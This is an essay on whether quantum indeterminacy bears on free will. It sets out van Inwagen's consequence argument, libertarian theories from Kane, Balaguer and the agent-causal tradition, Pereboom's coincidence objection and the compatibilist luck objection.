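# Quantum indeterminacy, human behaviour and the compatibilism debate

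## What determinism is and why it seems to threaten free will

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Free will, in the sense behind the traditional problem, is the ability to do something other than what one actually does. Determinism seems to threaten this ability, because if the state of the world a thousand years ago already fixed what a person will do this afternoon, it is not obvious how that person could do anything else. Determinism may be false, since quantum mechanics, as physicists usually understand it, gives only probabilities for single events. Philosophers disagree sharply about whether its falsity would make anyone free.

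### One possible future

Many writers still define determinism with a formula from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will*: "there is at any instant exactly one physically possible future" (quoted in Potter, Ellis and Mitchell, 2025, *Reframing the Free Will Debate*). A future is physically possible if it can follow from the present without violating the laws of nature. In *The Powers of Rational Beings*, van Inwagen (2009) asks what would happen if God rolled history back to noon on 11 March 1893 and then let it go forward again. If determinism is true, every replay would include the same two world wars, identical in every detail, and an assassin would kill John F. Kennedy in Dallas on the same day.

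In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and that can carry out any calculation. For such an intelligence, "the future as well as the past would be present to its eyes", in the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives. The image is slightly misleading because it makes determinism sound like a claim about what someone could predict. Determinism concerns only what the state of the world and the laws jointly entail, whether or not anyone can work it out. Mathematicians have shown that no intelligence inside a world like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future, even if the world is deterministic, while parts of a world with chancy laws might be highly predictable.

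The state that determines later events has to be that of the whole world. Suppose Mary notices Sirius and decides to stay outside a little longer. The state of the solar system a month ago did not determine her decision, because the light that caught her eye was still on its way. Only a state that includes everything whose influence could reach Mary before she decided could determine what she did.

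Determinism differs from the claim that every event has a cause, though people often express it that way. A law might give an event only a 70 per cent chance of happening, given everything that came before. If the event happens, it can still have causes that made it likely but didn't guarantee it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), philosophers now generally accept that every event might have a cause even if determinism is false, though some older arguments about free will relied on treating the two claims as equivalent.

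Determinism also differs from fatalism, the view that certain things will happen whatever anyone does, as in stories where a man tries to escape a prophecy and ends up fulfilling it. Determinism does not imply this. In a deterministic world, people's deliberations and choices are among the causes of what happens. If someone raises a hand because they chose to, the hand would have stayed down without that choice. The worry is that the choice was itself caused, by a chain of events that began before the person was born.

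### A photon at a half-silvered mirror

A half-silvered mirror reflects half the light that falls on it and lets the other half through. Light comes in photons, and a detector registers a photon whole or not at all. So if an experimenter sends a single photon at the mirror and puts a detector on each outgoing path, only one detector clicks. What, if anything, determines which detector that is?

Quantum mechanics describes the photon by a wave function, a mathematical object from which physicists calculate what measurements will show. While nobody measures anything, the wave function changes according to the Schrödinger equation, and the change is deterministic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory* explains, the state at any one time, with the equation, uniquely determines the state at every other time. For a photon that has met the mirror,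 the equation yields a superposition, a weighted sum of the two alternatives. Leaving aside a detail about phase, it is

ψ = (1/√2) transmitted + (1/√2) reflected.

Chance first enters with the Born rule, which Max Born proposed in 1926. Under this rule, the probability of a result is the squared magnitude of the number in front of its term in the wave function. Here that is (1/√2)², or one half, for each detector. After the click, physicists replace the superposition with the single term that matches the result. This step, called collapse, does not follow from the Schrödinger equation.

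The superposition differs from ordinary ignorance about which way the photon went. If the experimenter removes the detectors and brings the two paths together at a second half-silvered mirror, with the path lengths carefully matched, every photon leaves by the same exit. If half the photons had simply been transmitted at the first mirror and half reflected, they would split evenly again at the second. Standard quantum mechanics therefore predicts some results with certainty and others only with probabilities, depending on the state and on what the physicist measures. Galvão, de Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Random Number Generators*, make the same point with a particle's spin: if the spin is prepared to point up along one axis, a measurement along that axis always gives "up", but the theory gives only probabilities for a measurement along a perpendicular axis.

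A tossed coin also has a probability of one half, but only because the person calling heads doesn't know enough about the toss. When experimenters control a coin's starting conditions precisely and exclude outside interference, it behaves the same way every time. In standard theory, there is no such unknown fact about the photon. According to *Randomness* (2023), the whole apparatus contains "no placeholder for information" that could settle, or even hint at, the coming result. Engineers build devices that rely on this unpredictability. In the generator that *A Fast and Compact Quantum Random Number Generator* presents, detectors on the two paths flip a switch between 0 and 1, and the flips supply the random signal.

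Quantum indeterminacy means that a description of a system that is complete by the standards of quantum theory gives only probabilities for most measurement results. Physicists and philosophers disagree about what the theory implies about the world, and two well-developed interpretations, pilot-wave theory and many-worlds, are deterministic. On the usual interpretation, though, two photons in exactly the same state can hit the same mirror and trigger different detectors. If God replayed 1893, events could then turn out differently.

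### The consequence argument

The best-known argument that determinism threatens free will occurred to van Inwagen in the autumn of 1965, when he was a first-year graduate student at the University of Rochester. A fellow student had told him that most philosophers considered free will and determinism compatible, and he thought of the argument, more or less complete, in reply. It took another ten years to get into print. Van Inwagen recalls in *Thinking about Free Will* that referees kept rejecting it because they thought its conclusion was known to be false.

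The idea is that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. What happened before we were born is not up to us, and neither are the laws. So the consequences of both, including our present acts, are not up to us either.

The argument depends on a rule about what van Inwagen calls "untouchable" facts. A fact is untouchable if no human being can do anything about it, or ever could have, whatever they knew and however lucky they were. The extinction of the dinosaurs is untouchable, but the contents of a locked safe are not, since someone might guess the combination. His Principle is that if *p* is untouchable, and it is also untouchable that if *p* then *q*, then *q* is untouchable. For example, nobody can do anything about the fact that the last dinosaur died long before they were born, or about the fact that if it did, they have never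 seen a living one. So nobody can do anything about never having seen a living dinosaur. The Principle is hard to fault in a case like this, and van Inwagen claims that it works just as well for human actions.

The 1983 version makes the steps explicit. Write □p for "it is logically necessary that p", and Np for "p, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". There are two rules of inference:

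- Alpha: from □p, infer Np.
- Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Let H be a full description of the world at some moment before there were any people, L the conjunction of all the laws of nature, and P any truth, for instance that van Inwagen is writing a book. Suppose that determinism is true.

1. □((H & L) → P). This is what determinism amounts to: the past and the laws together entail P.
2. □(H → (L → P)). The same claim, rearranged.
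3. N(H → (L → P)). From line 2, by Alpha.
4. NH. Premise: no one has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L → P). From lines 3 and 4, by Beta.
6. NL. Premise: no one has a choice about the laws.
7. NP. From lines 5 and 6, by Beta.

Since P was an arbitrary truth, no one has ever had a choice about anything.

H describes the remote past rather than the previous minute because recent causes can seem less threatening to free will. If Ted goes to the fridge for a beer because the game is on and he is thirsty, those causes look like his reasons, and few people would feel threatened by them. It is much more alarming that the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws of nature, entails Ted's trip to the fridge, because he had no influence over the world in 1900.

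The argument also avoids a well-known mistake that fatalists have sometimes made. Necessarily, if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, then it will rain tomorrow. But even if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, it does not follow that rain tomorrow is necessary. Van Inwagen concludes only that nobody has a choice about P, not that P is necessary, and he derives this from premises that are themselves about having no choice.

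*How to Make Beta Better* observes that much of the later discussion concerns whether Beta is valid. Beta is invalid in its original form. Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that Alpha and Beta together would license the step from Np and Nq to N(p & q), and that this step fails. Suppose nobody tossed a fair coin, though somebody could have. No one had a choice about its not landing heads, because no one could have made it land heads. The same goes for tails. But someone did have a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails, because they could have tossed it.

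Van Inwagen conceded the point and strengthened the operator. In the revised version, p is beyond our choice only if no one can, or ever could, do anything such that p *might* be false if they did it. The coin is no longer a counterexample, since tossing it might have produced heads. The premises about the past and the laws still seem to hold, because no one can do anything such that, if they did it, the dinosaurs might not have died out. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield kept the old operator and repaired the rule instead, requiring that p *logically entail* q. Applied to H and L together, their rule gives the conclusion in one step. The counterexample therefore exposed a real flaw in the logic, but it is fairly easy to fix, and the serious disagreement is elsewhere.

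Suppose Alice, a prisoner in a deterministic world, is going to stay in her cell. Is she able to escape? Any future in which she escapes must be discontinuous with the actual past, follow a past that differs all the way back to the Big Bang, or obey different laws. Van Inwagen finds it obvious that Alice cannot bring about any such future. His opponents think that people in deterministic worlds are often able, in the ordinary sense of the word, to do things they will not do, and that the argument must therefore go wrong somewhere.

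### Who accepts what

People who accept the conclusion of the consequence argument are called incompatibilists, because they hold that free will and determinism cannot both be true. Some of them, called libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics), are sure that people have free will and infer that determinism is false. Others, called hard determinists, accept determinism and deny that people have free will.

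Few strict hard determinists remain, since most philosophers now defer to quantum mechanics. Most free will sceptics today hold instead that people lack the freedom needed to deserve praise and blame, whether or not determinism is true. The consequence argument addresses only the case where determinism is true, so these sceptics need another argument to rule out freedom in an indeterministic world.

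Compatibilists hold that people could have free will even if determinism were true, so they have to reject a premise or the rule of transfer. Van Inwagen considers either hard to accept. Compatibilists do not have to believe in determinism, and many are agnostic about it. Proof that physics is indeterministic would not affect their position, which concerns only what would follow if determinism were true.

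Philosophers use "free will" and "compatibilism" in different senses, which can cause confusion. For van Inwagen, free will is the ability to do otherwise, and compatibilism is the claim that determinism leaves that ability in place. Many other philosophers now use "free will" for whatever control moral responsibility requires, and "compatibilism" for the view that this control could exist in a deterministic world. Someone can therefore be a compatibilist about responsibility while accepting everything van Inwagen says about the ability to do otherwise.

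### From the swerve to the new physics

Libertarians are the only party whose view requires determinism to be false, and they have looked to physics for help since antiquity. The Greek atomists Leucippus and Democritus taught that everything consists of atoms moving through the void by necessity. Epicurus, around 300 BC, kept the atoms but denied that physical necessity governs free action. He proposed that an atom occasionally swerves very slightly from its path, at no fixed time or place, and so breaks the chain of necessity. This idea survives mainly in the poem of his Roman follower Lucretius. The Stoic Chrysippus answered the same worry without positing any break in the chain of causes. He argued that an act is up to us if its causes flow through us, which makes him a forerunner of the compatibilists.

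Epicurus had no observation to support his idea of swerving atoms, but in the 1920s physicists seemed to have found one. The British astronomer Arthur Eddington wrote in *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928) that physics was no longer committed to deterministic law and no longer gave grounds for objecting to free will. But he found it absurd that a decision should depend on one key atom in the brain, so he supposed that the mind must somehow change the probabilities for large groups of atoms, a supposition that goes well beyond quantum mechanics.

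The American physicist and Nobel laureate Arthur Compton was less troubled by the question of scale. In 1931 he described an apparatus in which a stick of dynamite explodes or not depending on which light-sensitive cell a single photon enters. With a suitable amplifier, an event with no determining cause can thus have effects of any size, and Compton thought that the nervous system might be such an amplifier.

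They conflated three questions that need separate answers: whether physics is indeterministic, whether that indeterminism affects human behaviour, and whether it would matter for freedom if it did.

The photon at the mirror bears only on whether physics is indeterministic, and what it shows about that depends on how one interprets quantum theory. Compton's dynamite shows that quantum chance can have large effects, but does not show that it does so in a brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on determinism describes a world whose laws are strict except that, once in a thousand years, a particle pops into existence somewhere within a thousand light years. Determinism is false in that world, yet it is "deterministic enough" for every worry about free action to remain. Many philosophers believe that our world is like this in the respects that matter. Potter and colleagues, who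 reject this view, call it near-determinism. On this view, quantum chance is real but averages out, completely or almost completely, before it reaches neurons and actions.

Suppose that quantum indeterminacy does not average out, and that a decision sometimes depends on an event that nothing determined. Compatibilists will say that freedom never required such events. Libertarians will welcome them, but must then explain how the decision can be the agent's own doing if nothing beforehand determined it. Van Inwagen, who believes in free will and thinks it incompatible with determinism, admits that he does not know how to explain that.

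## The libertarian view that some choices are undetermined and still our own

Van Inwagen is unusual among libertarians in admitting that he cannot explain how an undetermined decision could be the agent's own doing. Most others offer an explanation, and they differ mainly over where to put the indeterminism: among the thoughts that come to mind during deliberation, at the moment of choice, or in a gap that the agent fills as a special kind of cause. They all try to answer the luck objection, which says that if nothing before a choice settles its outcome, the outcome is a matter of luck.

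In *Libertarianism*, the philosopher Mark Balaguer (2023) says that a libertarian explanation must show that some of our decisions are both undetermined and "appropriately non-random", meaning that the agent is involved in them in the right way, for instance by controlling which option she picks. The indeterminacy must also contribute to that involvement, making her freer than she would be without it. If someone's desires produced the matching choice every time with a probability of at least 0.9999999, her decisions would be strictly undetermined and plainly hers, but she would be no less free without the tiny remainder of chance.

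### Chance in what comes to mind

In 1978 Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, sketched a theory on the libertarians' behalf in an essay called "On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want". In this theory, chance affects which considerations occur to a person, and the decision then follows from those considerations.

Suppose a woman is thinking over a job offer in a city where she once lived. There is a 40 per cent chance that she will remember how miserable the winters made her. If she remembers, she will turn the job down, and if she doesn't, she will take it. Before she starts thinking, both futures are physically possible. Once she has either remembered or failed to remember, her decision follows from her reasons as a compatibilist would describe it, and no chance event comes between her judgement and her choice.

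Alfred Mele worked this out in more detail. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* explains, he limits chance to whether certain beliefs come to mind, where a person would not control this even in a deterministic world. People don't decide which memories will come up, so a person loses little or no control if chance plays a part. She also gains what Mele calls "ultimate control", because events outside her are never enough beforehand to bring about her decision. Laura Ekstrom's earlier account put the indeterminism slightly later, in the forming of preferences, by which she meant desires that a person arrives at by critically evaluating what is good. She held that a person partly consists of her preferences and her capacity to form them, so a decision that follows from an undetermined preference comes from the person herself.

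Information Philosopher's *Robert Kane's Libertarianism*, in which Bob Doyle defends his own two-stage model, quotes a mechanism that Kane proposed in 1985 for everyday practical choices. Kane imagined neurons that each have a probability of one half of firing within a short interval. A dozen such neurons have 2¹², or 4,096, possible firing patterns. Most patterns would bring something to mind, for example by calling up a memory or directing attention to some detail. Some would do nothing, and the process would then continue, like a spinning wheel, until it hit on something worth considering. The person would then assess the idea and accept or reject it.

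Kane thought two-stage models were part of the truth but unsuitable for moral choices, because once the agent has her options, it is determined that she will take the one that looks best. Doyle replies that nothing determined her choice before she began deliberating, and Kane has come to agree.

A more damaging objection uses the incompatibilists' own reasoning. It is not up to the woman whether the memory surfaces. It is also not up to her that she turns the job down if it surfaces, because her judgement determines her decision. By a principle much like van Inwagen's rule Beta, it follows that turning the job down is not up to her. Defenders of the two-stage model have to reject this principle, but then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, it is unclear why they should be incompatibilists. Doyle endorses a view of this kind and Ekstrom once did, although Balaguer writes that,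 to the best of his knowledge, nobody ever has. Ekstrom has since criticised her old account and moved the indeterminism to the moment of choice.

### Kane's self-forming actions

Kane's theory is the most discussed libertarian account that places indeterminism at the moment of choice. In *Free Will*, Kane recalls that in the 1960s his mentor Wilfrid Sellars challenged him to reconcile libertarian free will with modern science. He expected this to take three or four weeks, but he was still working on it forty-five years later. He ruled out immaterial minds and uncaused causes, which P. F. Strawson had dismissed as "panicky metaphysics".

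Kane starts from responsibility in his chapter of *Four Views on Free Will* (Fischer, Kane and colleagues, 2007). He imagines attending the trial of a young man who has beaten someone to death in a robbery. As the court hears how he was neglected and abused as a child, some of our anger shifts to the people who mistreated him. We still want to know whether those influences entirely determined what he became or whether he was partly responsible for it.

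On Kane's account, a person has "ultimate responsibility" for an action only if they are at least partly responsible for anything that is a sufficient cause or motive of it. This does not require every free act to be undetermined. When Martin Luther broke with Rome and said he could do no other, he may have been literally right, and he could still be responsible if his own earlier choices had made him the man he was. But if a person's character explains a choice, and earlier choices explain the character, the chain cannot go back for ever, so some of the person's choices must have had no sufficient cause. Kane calls these self-forming actions.

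Being undetermined is not enough to make an action self-forming. J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses a three-foot putt because of a nervous twitch, and Kane adds an assassin who twitches and shoots the prime minister's aide instead of the prime minister. If an undetermined quantum event caused the twitch, each man could have done otherwise, but neither missed freely. Kane also imagines a world in which God has fixed everyone's motives in advance, and chance occasionally makes people fail at what they are trying to do. These people have alternatives, but only by accident. Kane concludes that a self-forming choice must meet "plurality conditions", which require that the agent make it voluntarily, on purpose and for reasons, whichever way it goes. So her will cannot already be set on one option before she chooses, because she sets it by making the choice.

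Kane's main example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. She believes she ought to stop and call for help, but she badly wants to get to the meeting. In Kane's 1996 version of the theory, she makes an effort to resist the temptation to walk on, and the strength of this effort is indeterminate. He compares it to an electron approaching a thin barrier. The electron does not have both an exact position and an exact momentum, so nothing determines whether it will get through. Kane admits that this is only an analogy, because quantum fluctuations usually make no noticeable difference to processes involving many neurons. He suggests that her inner conflict makes her brain activity chaotic, so that tiny differences grow quickly and indeterminacy in single neurons could spread through the whole process. He acknowledges that whether brains do this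 is an empirical question.

If the woman stops to help, she has succeeded at something she was trying to do. Kane compares her with a husband who swings his arm at a glass table to break it, where indeterminacy in his nerves leaves open whether the blow will be hard enough. If the table breaks, he can hardly tell his wife that chance did it. But if the woman walks on, she has failed at what she was trying to do, and the comparison no longer helps.

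From 1999, Kane therefore revised his theory so that she makes two efforts at once, one to make the moral choice and one to make the ambitious choice. He pictures two networks of neurons, one for each set of motives, connected so that activity in each creates noise that hinders the other. She chooses when one network reaches a threshold. Whichever network does, she succeeds in something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts as her own, and the obstacle she overcomes comes from her own will.

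Kane concedes that the noise reduces her control over each of the two things she is attempting, but denies that this makes her less responsible for the one she achieves. Suppose three assassins each kill a prime minister. Undetermined wavering in their arms gave one a 50 per cent chance of success and another 80 per cent, while the third was certain to hit. No court would match their sentences to these odds by giving them 50, 80 and 100 years. Chance did not cause the killings either. If someone catches a disease despite a vaccination, the virus caused the disease, although the vaccination affected its probability. Similarly, Kane argues, the woman's reasons and efforts cause her choice, and the indeterminism only makes their success less likely.

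Kane thinks it makes sense to try to make two incompatible choices at once when both motives help define who a person is and she wants to give each "a fighting chance". He accepts that it is usually irrational, for example when someone just wants to open a jammed door. The person need not be aware of making two efforts, since his theory is about what goes on beneath her experience of being torn.

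Kane has more difficulty explaining why the efforts are free. The husband is responsible for the broken table because he freely tried to break it, and the assassins freely decided to shoot. These examples show that a risk of failure does not excuse someone who has already formed a will, but the businesswoman is still forming hers when chance enters. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, the comparison works only if her two efforts are themselves free, and Kane has to explain why they are. He answers that earlier free choices shaped the motives behind them, but this cannot be true of a person's first self-forming choices. Mele, and later Kane, point out that a small child makes those. A boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves a little credit, even if there was a chance that he would snatch it, and greater responsibility can build up from many such beginnings.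 Less is at stake in a child's choice, but the difficulty remains, because even a little credit requires that the decision was the boy's own doing.

### Balaguer's torn decisions

Balaguer, whose account does not require the double effort, concentrates on "torn decisions", in which a person has reasons for several options, has no belief about which is best, and decides while still feeling torn. People make such decisions several times a day, for instance between eggs and cereal, and occasionally make one that will change their lives. Torn decisions differ from choices between two nearly identical things, where nobody feels torn, and from choices in which the person already leans one way.

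Balaguer's standard example, which Pereboom quotes at length in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, is about Ralph, who cannot decide whether to leave Mayberry for New York. He might play for the Giants and star on Broadway if he goes, or marry and manage a local restaurant if he stays. His reasons balance, which makes this a "torn decision", and he just decides to go. Balaguer considers the case in which each option had a probability of about one half, given everything before the choice, and nothing outside Ralph's conscious reasons and thought influenced which one he picked. In that case, he argues, Ralph picked consciously and on purpose, and nobody could have more control over a torn decision. If a hidden cause had tipped the balance, that cause would have settled the matter and Ralph would have had less control, so indeterminacy contributes to his authorship.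 For Balaguer the decision is an event in Ralph's brain, so the account is compatible with materialism.

Whether anyone is in Ralph's position depends on whether the right neural events are undetermined, and Balaguer thinks there is no good argument yet that they are. He says the feeling of freedom is no evidence, because we can no more detect subatomic indeterminism by intuition than we can count the planets around Alpha Centauri that way. He also rejects the argument that we must have undetermined choices because we are morally responsible. If responsibility depended on a disputed claim in physics, we would have to settle that claim before we could be sure that anyone was responsible. He considers it equally premature to say that science has refuted libertarianism. He therefore defends the possibility of libertarian freedom and leaves the question of whether it exists to future research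 on the brain.

### The agent as a cause

Other libertarians think that no arrangement of reasons, efforts and probabilities can give the agent control over a choice. Thomas Reid in 1788 and Roderick Chisholm in the 1960s held that in a free action the person causes something, and that this does not consist in one event causing another. When water dissolves sugar, most philosophers would say that the causes are events involving the water. On the agent-causal view, the cause of a free choice is the agent herself, a lasting thing rather than an event. She starts a new chain of causes, and nothing determines her to start it.

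One problem for this view is how an agent's reasons can explain her choice if she alone causes it. Timothy O'Connor replies that a reason explains a decision when the agent already had a desire and causes herself to form the intention to satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that explanation does not work this way elsewhere. If a drought explains why lightning started a brush fire, that is because the dryness helped cause the fire, not because of some feature of the fire.

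In Randolph Clarke's version, both the agent and the agent's reasons cause a decision. Leo, for example, is deciding whether to tell the truth or lie. His awareness of the reasons for honesty has some probability of causing him to decide to tell the truth, and his awareness of the reasons for lying has some probability of causing him to decide to lie. But in Clarke's account, it is a law of nature that neither can produce a decision unless Leo also causes that decision. Helen Steward, in a 2012 book, also gives events a role. She describes agents as settling matters that were open until they acted, such as whether an arm will rise.

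Even some supporters of agent causation have called it mysterious. It now looks less isolated, since Clarke observes in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”* that a growing number of philosophers take seriously the idea that things, and not just events, are fundamental causes throughout nature. But this makes the view less useful to a libertarian, because if an electron is also a fundamental and undetermined cause of what it does, being such a cause cannot be what makes a person free.

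A few libertarians avoid the problem by denying that free actions need causes. Carl Ginet holds that the mark of a basic action is that it feels to the agent as if she is directly making it happen. But he allows that someone could produce an event with the same feel by stimulating her brain, and then she would not be in control of anything.

### Minds that select quantum outcomes

Some scientists have tried to say where in physics an agent could intervene. The neurophysiologist John Eccles suggested in 1953 that some neurons are "critically poised" between firing and not firing, so that a mind could tip them with a very slight influence. Much later, he and the physicist Friedrich Beck proposed that the mind raises the probability that a nerve ending releases its chemical signal. The physicist Henry Stapp thinks instead that a person's mind chooses which question an observation puts to the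 brain, and when. On his proposal, no known law governs the timing, but the answers still follow the usual quantum probabilities, given by the Born rule. Frequent observation can hold a quantum system in its present state, so by steady attention a person might keep a plan of action in place until she acts on it.

Suarez (2009), in *Quantum randomness can be controlled by free will*, proposes that the mind arranges the order of quantum outcomes. If 53 per cent of the outcomes of a quantum process in the brain are 1s and the rest are 0s, he argues, quantum theory fixes only those long-run proportions. A mind could therefore arrange the digits to carry a message, as long as meaningless activity later restored the proportions. He suggests that restoring them may be one of the functions of sleep.

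Suarez bases his case on an experiment with pairs of photons and two moving beam-splitters. The motion meant that each beam-splitter acted first in its own frame of reference, yet the photons' results stayed correlated. He infers that the correlations originate outside space and time, and that a free mind could also act from there. But standard quantum mechanics also predicts that the correlations do not depend on which measurement comes first, and the experiment did not test whether a mind can influence an outcome.

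The proposal also conflicts with quantum theory, which it is meant to leave intact. When physicists prepare many systems separately in the same state, the Born rule gives each outcome its probability regardless of earlier outcomes. A message spelled out in the digits would violate this independence, as would outcomes during sleep that offset a surplus of ones from the day.

Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2010), in *Quantum randomness and free will*, accept that free will would change the probabilities. They consider a system with three possible outcomes, in the state

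ψ = cos θ |0⟩ + sin θ |1⟩ + 0 |2⟩.

The Born rule gives the outcomes 0, 1 and 2 the probabilities cos²θ, sin²θ and zero. On their proposal, a free mind could make either 0 or 1 certain, but could never produce 2. They acknowledge that such interventions would conflict with special relativity and not conserve energy on average. They expect the effects to be hard to find because they would be confined to tiny regions of the brain and hidden by surrounding noise. The proposal is testable in principle, and they suggest experiments.

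### Pereboom's coincidence argument

Derk Pereboom, a free will sceptic, thinks that agent causation is coherent and would make people morally responsible if it existed, but he objects that it fits badly with what we know about physics. Runyan's *Agent-causal libertarianism, statistical neural laws and wild coincidences* quotes Pereboom's example of a class of possible actions, each with a physical component, such as a pattern of neural firing, that has a probability of 0.32 given everything that came before.

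If people face such a choice 10,000 times and the physical probabilities are right, the action should occur about 3,200 times. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.32 × 0.68), or about 47, so there is a 95 per cent chance that the total will lie between roughly 3,109 and 3,291. But if agents settle each case by a power of their own, distinct from all the physical factors that incline them, they could refuse every time or agree every time. It is then unclear why their free choices should add up to something so close to 3,200.

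If the totals match, Pereboom argues, two independent sources have repeatedly agreed without any explanation, a coincidence he calls "too wild to be believed". If they don't match, agents are overriding the laws. With 4,500 occurrences, for example, the total would be almost 28 standard deviations too high, and anyone who could count them would notice. He considers overriding the better option for the agent-causal libertarian, but he thinks our best scientific theories count against it.

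Runyan replies that the argument assumes the probability is the same on every occasion, whatever the agent does. Findings in neuroscience suggest that the probability of a given behaviour fluctuates and changes with what people do. This is probably true, but it doesn't answer the argument. If the probability is 0.1 on half of the occasions and 0.54 on the other half, the expected total is still 3,200, and it is just as puzzling why free choices should match it. The reply succeeds only if there are occasions on which the physical facts, without the agent's own contribution, fix no probability at all.

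A better reply is that there are not two independent sources. In Clarke's theory, Leo's power to cause a decision never operates apart from his reasons, and it is subject to the laws. Baker argues in *Rejecting Pereboom's empirical objection to agent-causation* that the most plausible agent-causal view is of this kind and that Pereboom's objection does not apply to it. The agent's contribution is already included in the figure of 0.32, so there is no second source whose effects have to match that figure. But then the frequencies of outcomes would be the same if there were no agent causes, so they could not be evidence for or against agent causation.

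*Taming Pereboom's Wild Coincidences*, published in *Mind* in 2023, concludes that Pereboom's argument works if the laws are deterministic and fails if they are statistical. A comparison with photons makes this plausible. If each photon has a probability of 0.32 of reaching a certain detector, about 3,200 out of 10,000 will do so, although no mechanism keeps the total near that number. Twenty photons in a row could miss, with a probability of about 1 in 2,200. Statistical laws likewise permit long runs of refusals by an agent, and being able to refuse every time need not make her any likelier to do it. Pereboom would object that the agent's 0.32 comes from factors other than her, and that she can oppose them all. The dispute is therefore about whether her power to choose has probabilities of its own, as the photon does. If it doesn't, it would still be a coincidence for her choices to match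 the physical probabilities.

In *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, a December 2020 blog post, Philip Goff raises the same objection to the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who later wrote *Reframing the Free Will Debate* with Potter and Ellis. Mitchell argues that because physics is indeterministic, the present arrangement of atoms in a brain allows several next states. He calls this "causal slack" and says the organism settles which state occurs. Goff, who assumes incompatibilism for the sake of the discussion, replies that the slack is an illusion because quantum mechanics still fixes the probability of each state.

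Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that Goff will water his dragon tree. If someone made a million exact duplicates of him at the moment of decision, about 900,000 would water it. Repeating the experiment would give nearly the same figure each time, with a standard deviation of only 300. Goff sees no reason why the totals should be so regular if the choice were entirely up to each duplicate. A deterministic law is just a law that gives an outcome a probability of 1, and he thinks a law that gives it a probability of 0.9 constrains people no less.

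Following the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, Goff suggests on Mitchell's behalf that the laws of physics may describe only what happens when no other cause interferes. If organisms have causal powers that do not reduce to physics, the Born rule gives the probabilities in the absence of those powers, so an organism that shifts the probabilities breaks no law. This is what Pereboom calls overriding, but with a different account of what a law is. It is a claim about brains that future evidence could refute. It also makes quantum indeterminacy irrelevant, because an agent who can add a cause from outside physics could do so even if the laws of physics were deterministic.

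Kane and Balaguer do not face the coincidence problem. In their theories a person's reasons, efforts and choices are events in her brain, so the 0.32 is already the probability that she will choose as she does, given those reasons and efforts. No further cause has to match that probability, but they also cannot appeal to one to settle the choice. They have to show that a person whose reasons give her choice a probability of 0.32, or one half, controls it in a way that she would not if her reasons had determined it.

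## The sceptical view that chance gives no more control than necessity

Critics of libertarianism argue that a person has no more control over an undetermined choice than over a determined one, and may have less. Their argument is half of an old dilemma. If the past and the laws of nature determine an act, it is not up to the person who performs it. If they don't, the act happens by chance, and so is not up to that person either. Every act is either determined or undetermined, so no act is up to us.

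The consequence argument supports the first half of this dilemma, and the luck objection the second. Some physicists also accept the second half. *Quantum Will* (Latorre, 2013) points out that a free choice involves weighing options and foreseeing where they lead, and that a die roll involves neither. Eddington, who had welcomed the new physics as a release from determinism, came to a similar view. In a late remark quoted in Information Philosopher's *Free Will as Involving Indeterminacy and Inconceivable Without It*, he could find no "half-way house". Either chance settles what happens within the limits that quantum theory leaves open, so volition doesn't, or something else settles it and those limits are irrelevant.

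### How compatibilists first used the argument

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that an act is over in a moment, and that we can hold it against a person only if it came from something lasting in their character. An uncaused act would have no such connection to the person, and Hume thought that freedom from causes was chance. Moore's *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection* counts Hume among the early proponents of the luck objection and notes that even Kane has called it the most powerful objection libertarians face.

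The American philosopher Dickinson Miller gave the argument its classic form in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*, published under the name R. E. Hobart (Hobart, 1934). He observes that when people reproach themselves by saying "How thoughtless!" or "How selfish!", they attribute a bad trait to themselves. Blame therefore presupposes that the act came from the sort of person they were. Libertarians want to preserve blame, but they also say that a free act does not come wholly from the person's character, and Hobart thinks these claims contradict each other. To the extent that an act is undetermined, he writes, it is as if a "freakish demon" had put it into the man's mind, or as if his legs had suddenly carried him somewhere he did not want to go.

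A libertarian might answer that the self stands apart from its motives and chooses among them. Hobart compares this to a story about German villagers whose pastor explained to them how a locomotive worked. They nodded at every step, then asked him to confirm that there was a horse inside. Putting a second self inside the first raises the same question about the second self. Either its preference determined the decision, or nothing did.

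Hobart allows that determinism may be false, since there may be "slight undetermined swervings", but says that these would make people less free. He thinks that saying I produce my volitions is the same as saying my volitions are produced by me, so "determinism is free will expressed in the passive voice".

He assumes that whatever is undetermined in an act has no source in the person. This was a natural assumption when philosophers took all causes to be deterministic, but the idea of probabilistic causes became popular during the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a woman helps a stranger because her generosity made it 90 per cent likely that she would, her act is nothing like one prompted by a suggestion that a demon put into her mind.

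Hobart's article appeared in the journal *Mind*, which later published two more well-known attacks on indeterminism. In 1948, P. H. Nowell-Smith wrote that in an indeterministic universe he could decide to eat a piece of fish but could not do it, because the fish might turn into a stone. This confuses indeterminism with the absence of laws. Quantum mechanics gives probabilities for what will happen to the fish, and the probability that it will turn into a stone is negligible.

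J. J. C. Smart's 1961 article was more careful. He defined determinism as the view that the universe has "unbroken causal continuity", and indeterminism as the view that it is to some extent a matter of "pure chance". He said that a believer in free will needs a theory that is neither, and that no such theory is possible. In a passage that Information Philosopher quotes, he also said that he would feel less free if a quantum trigger in his brain might make him leap into the garden and eat a slug.

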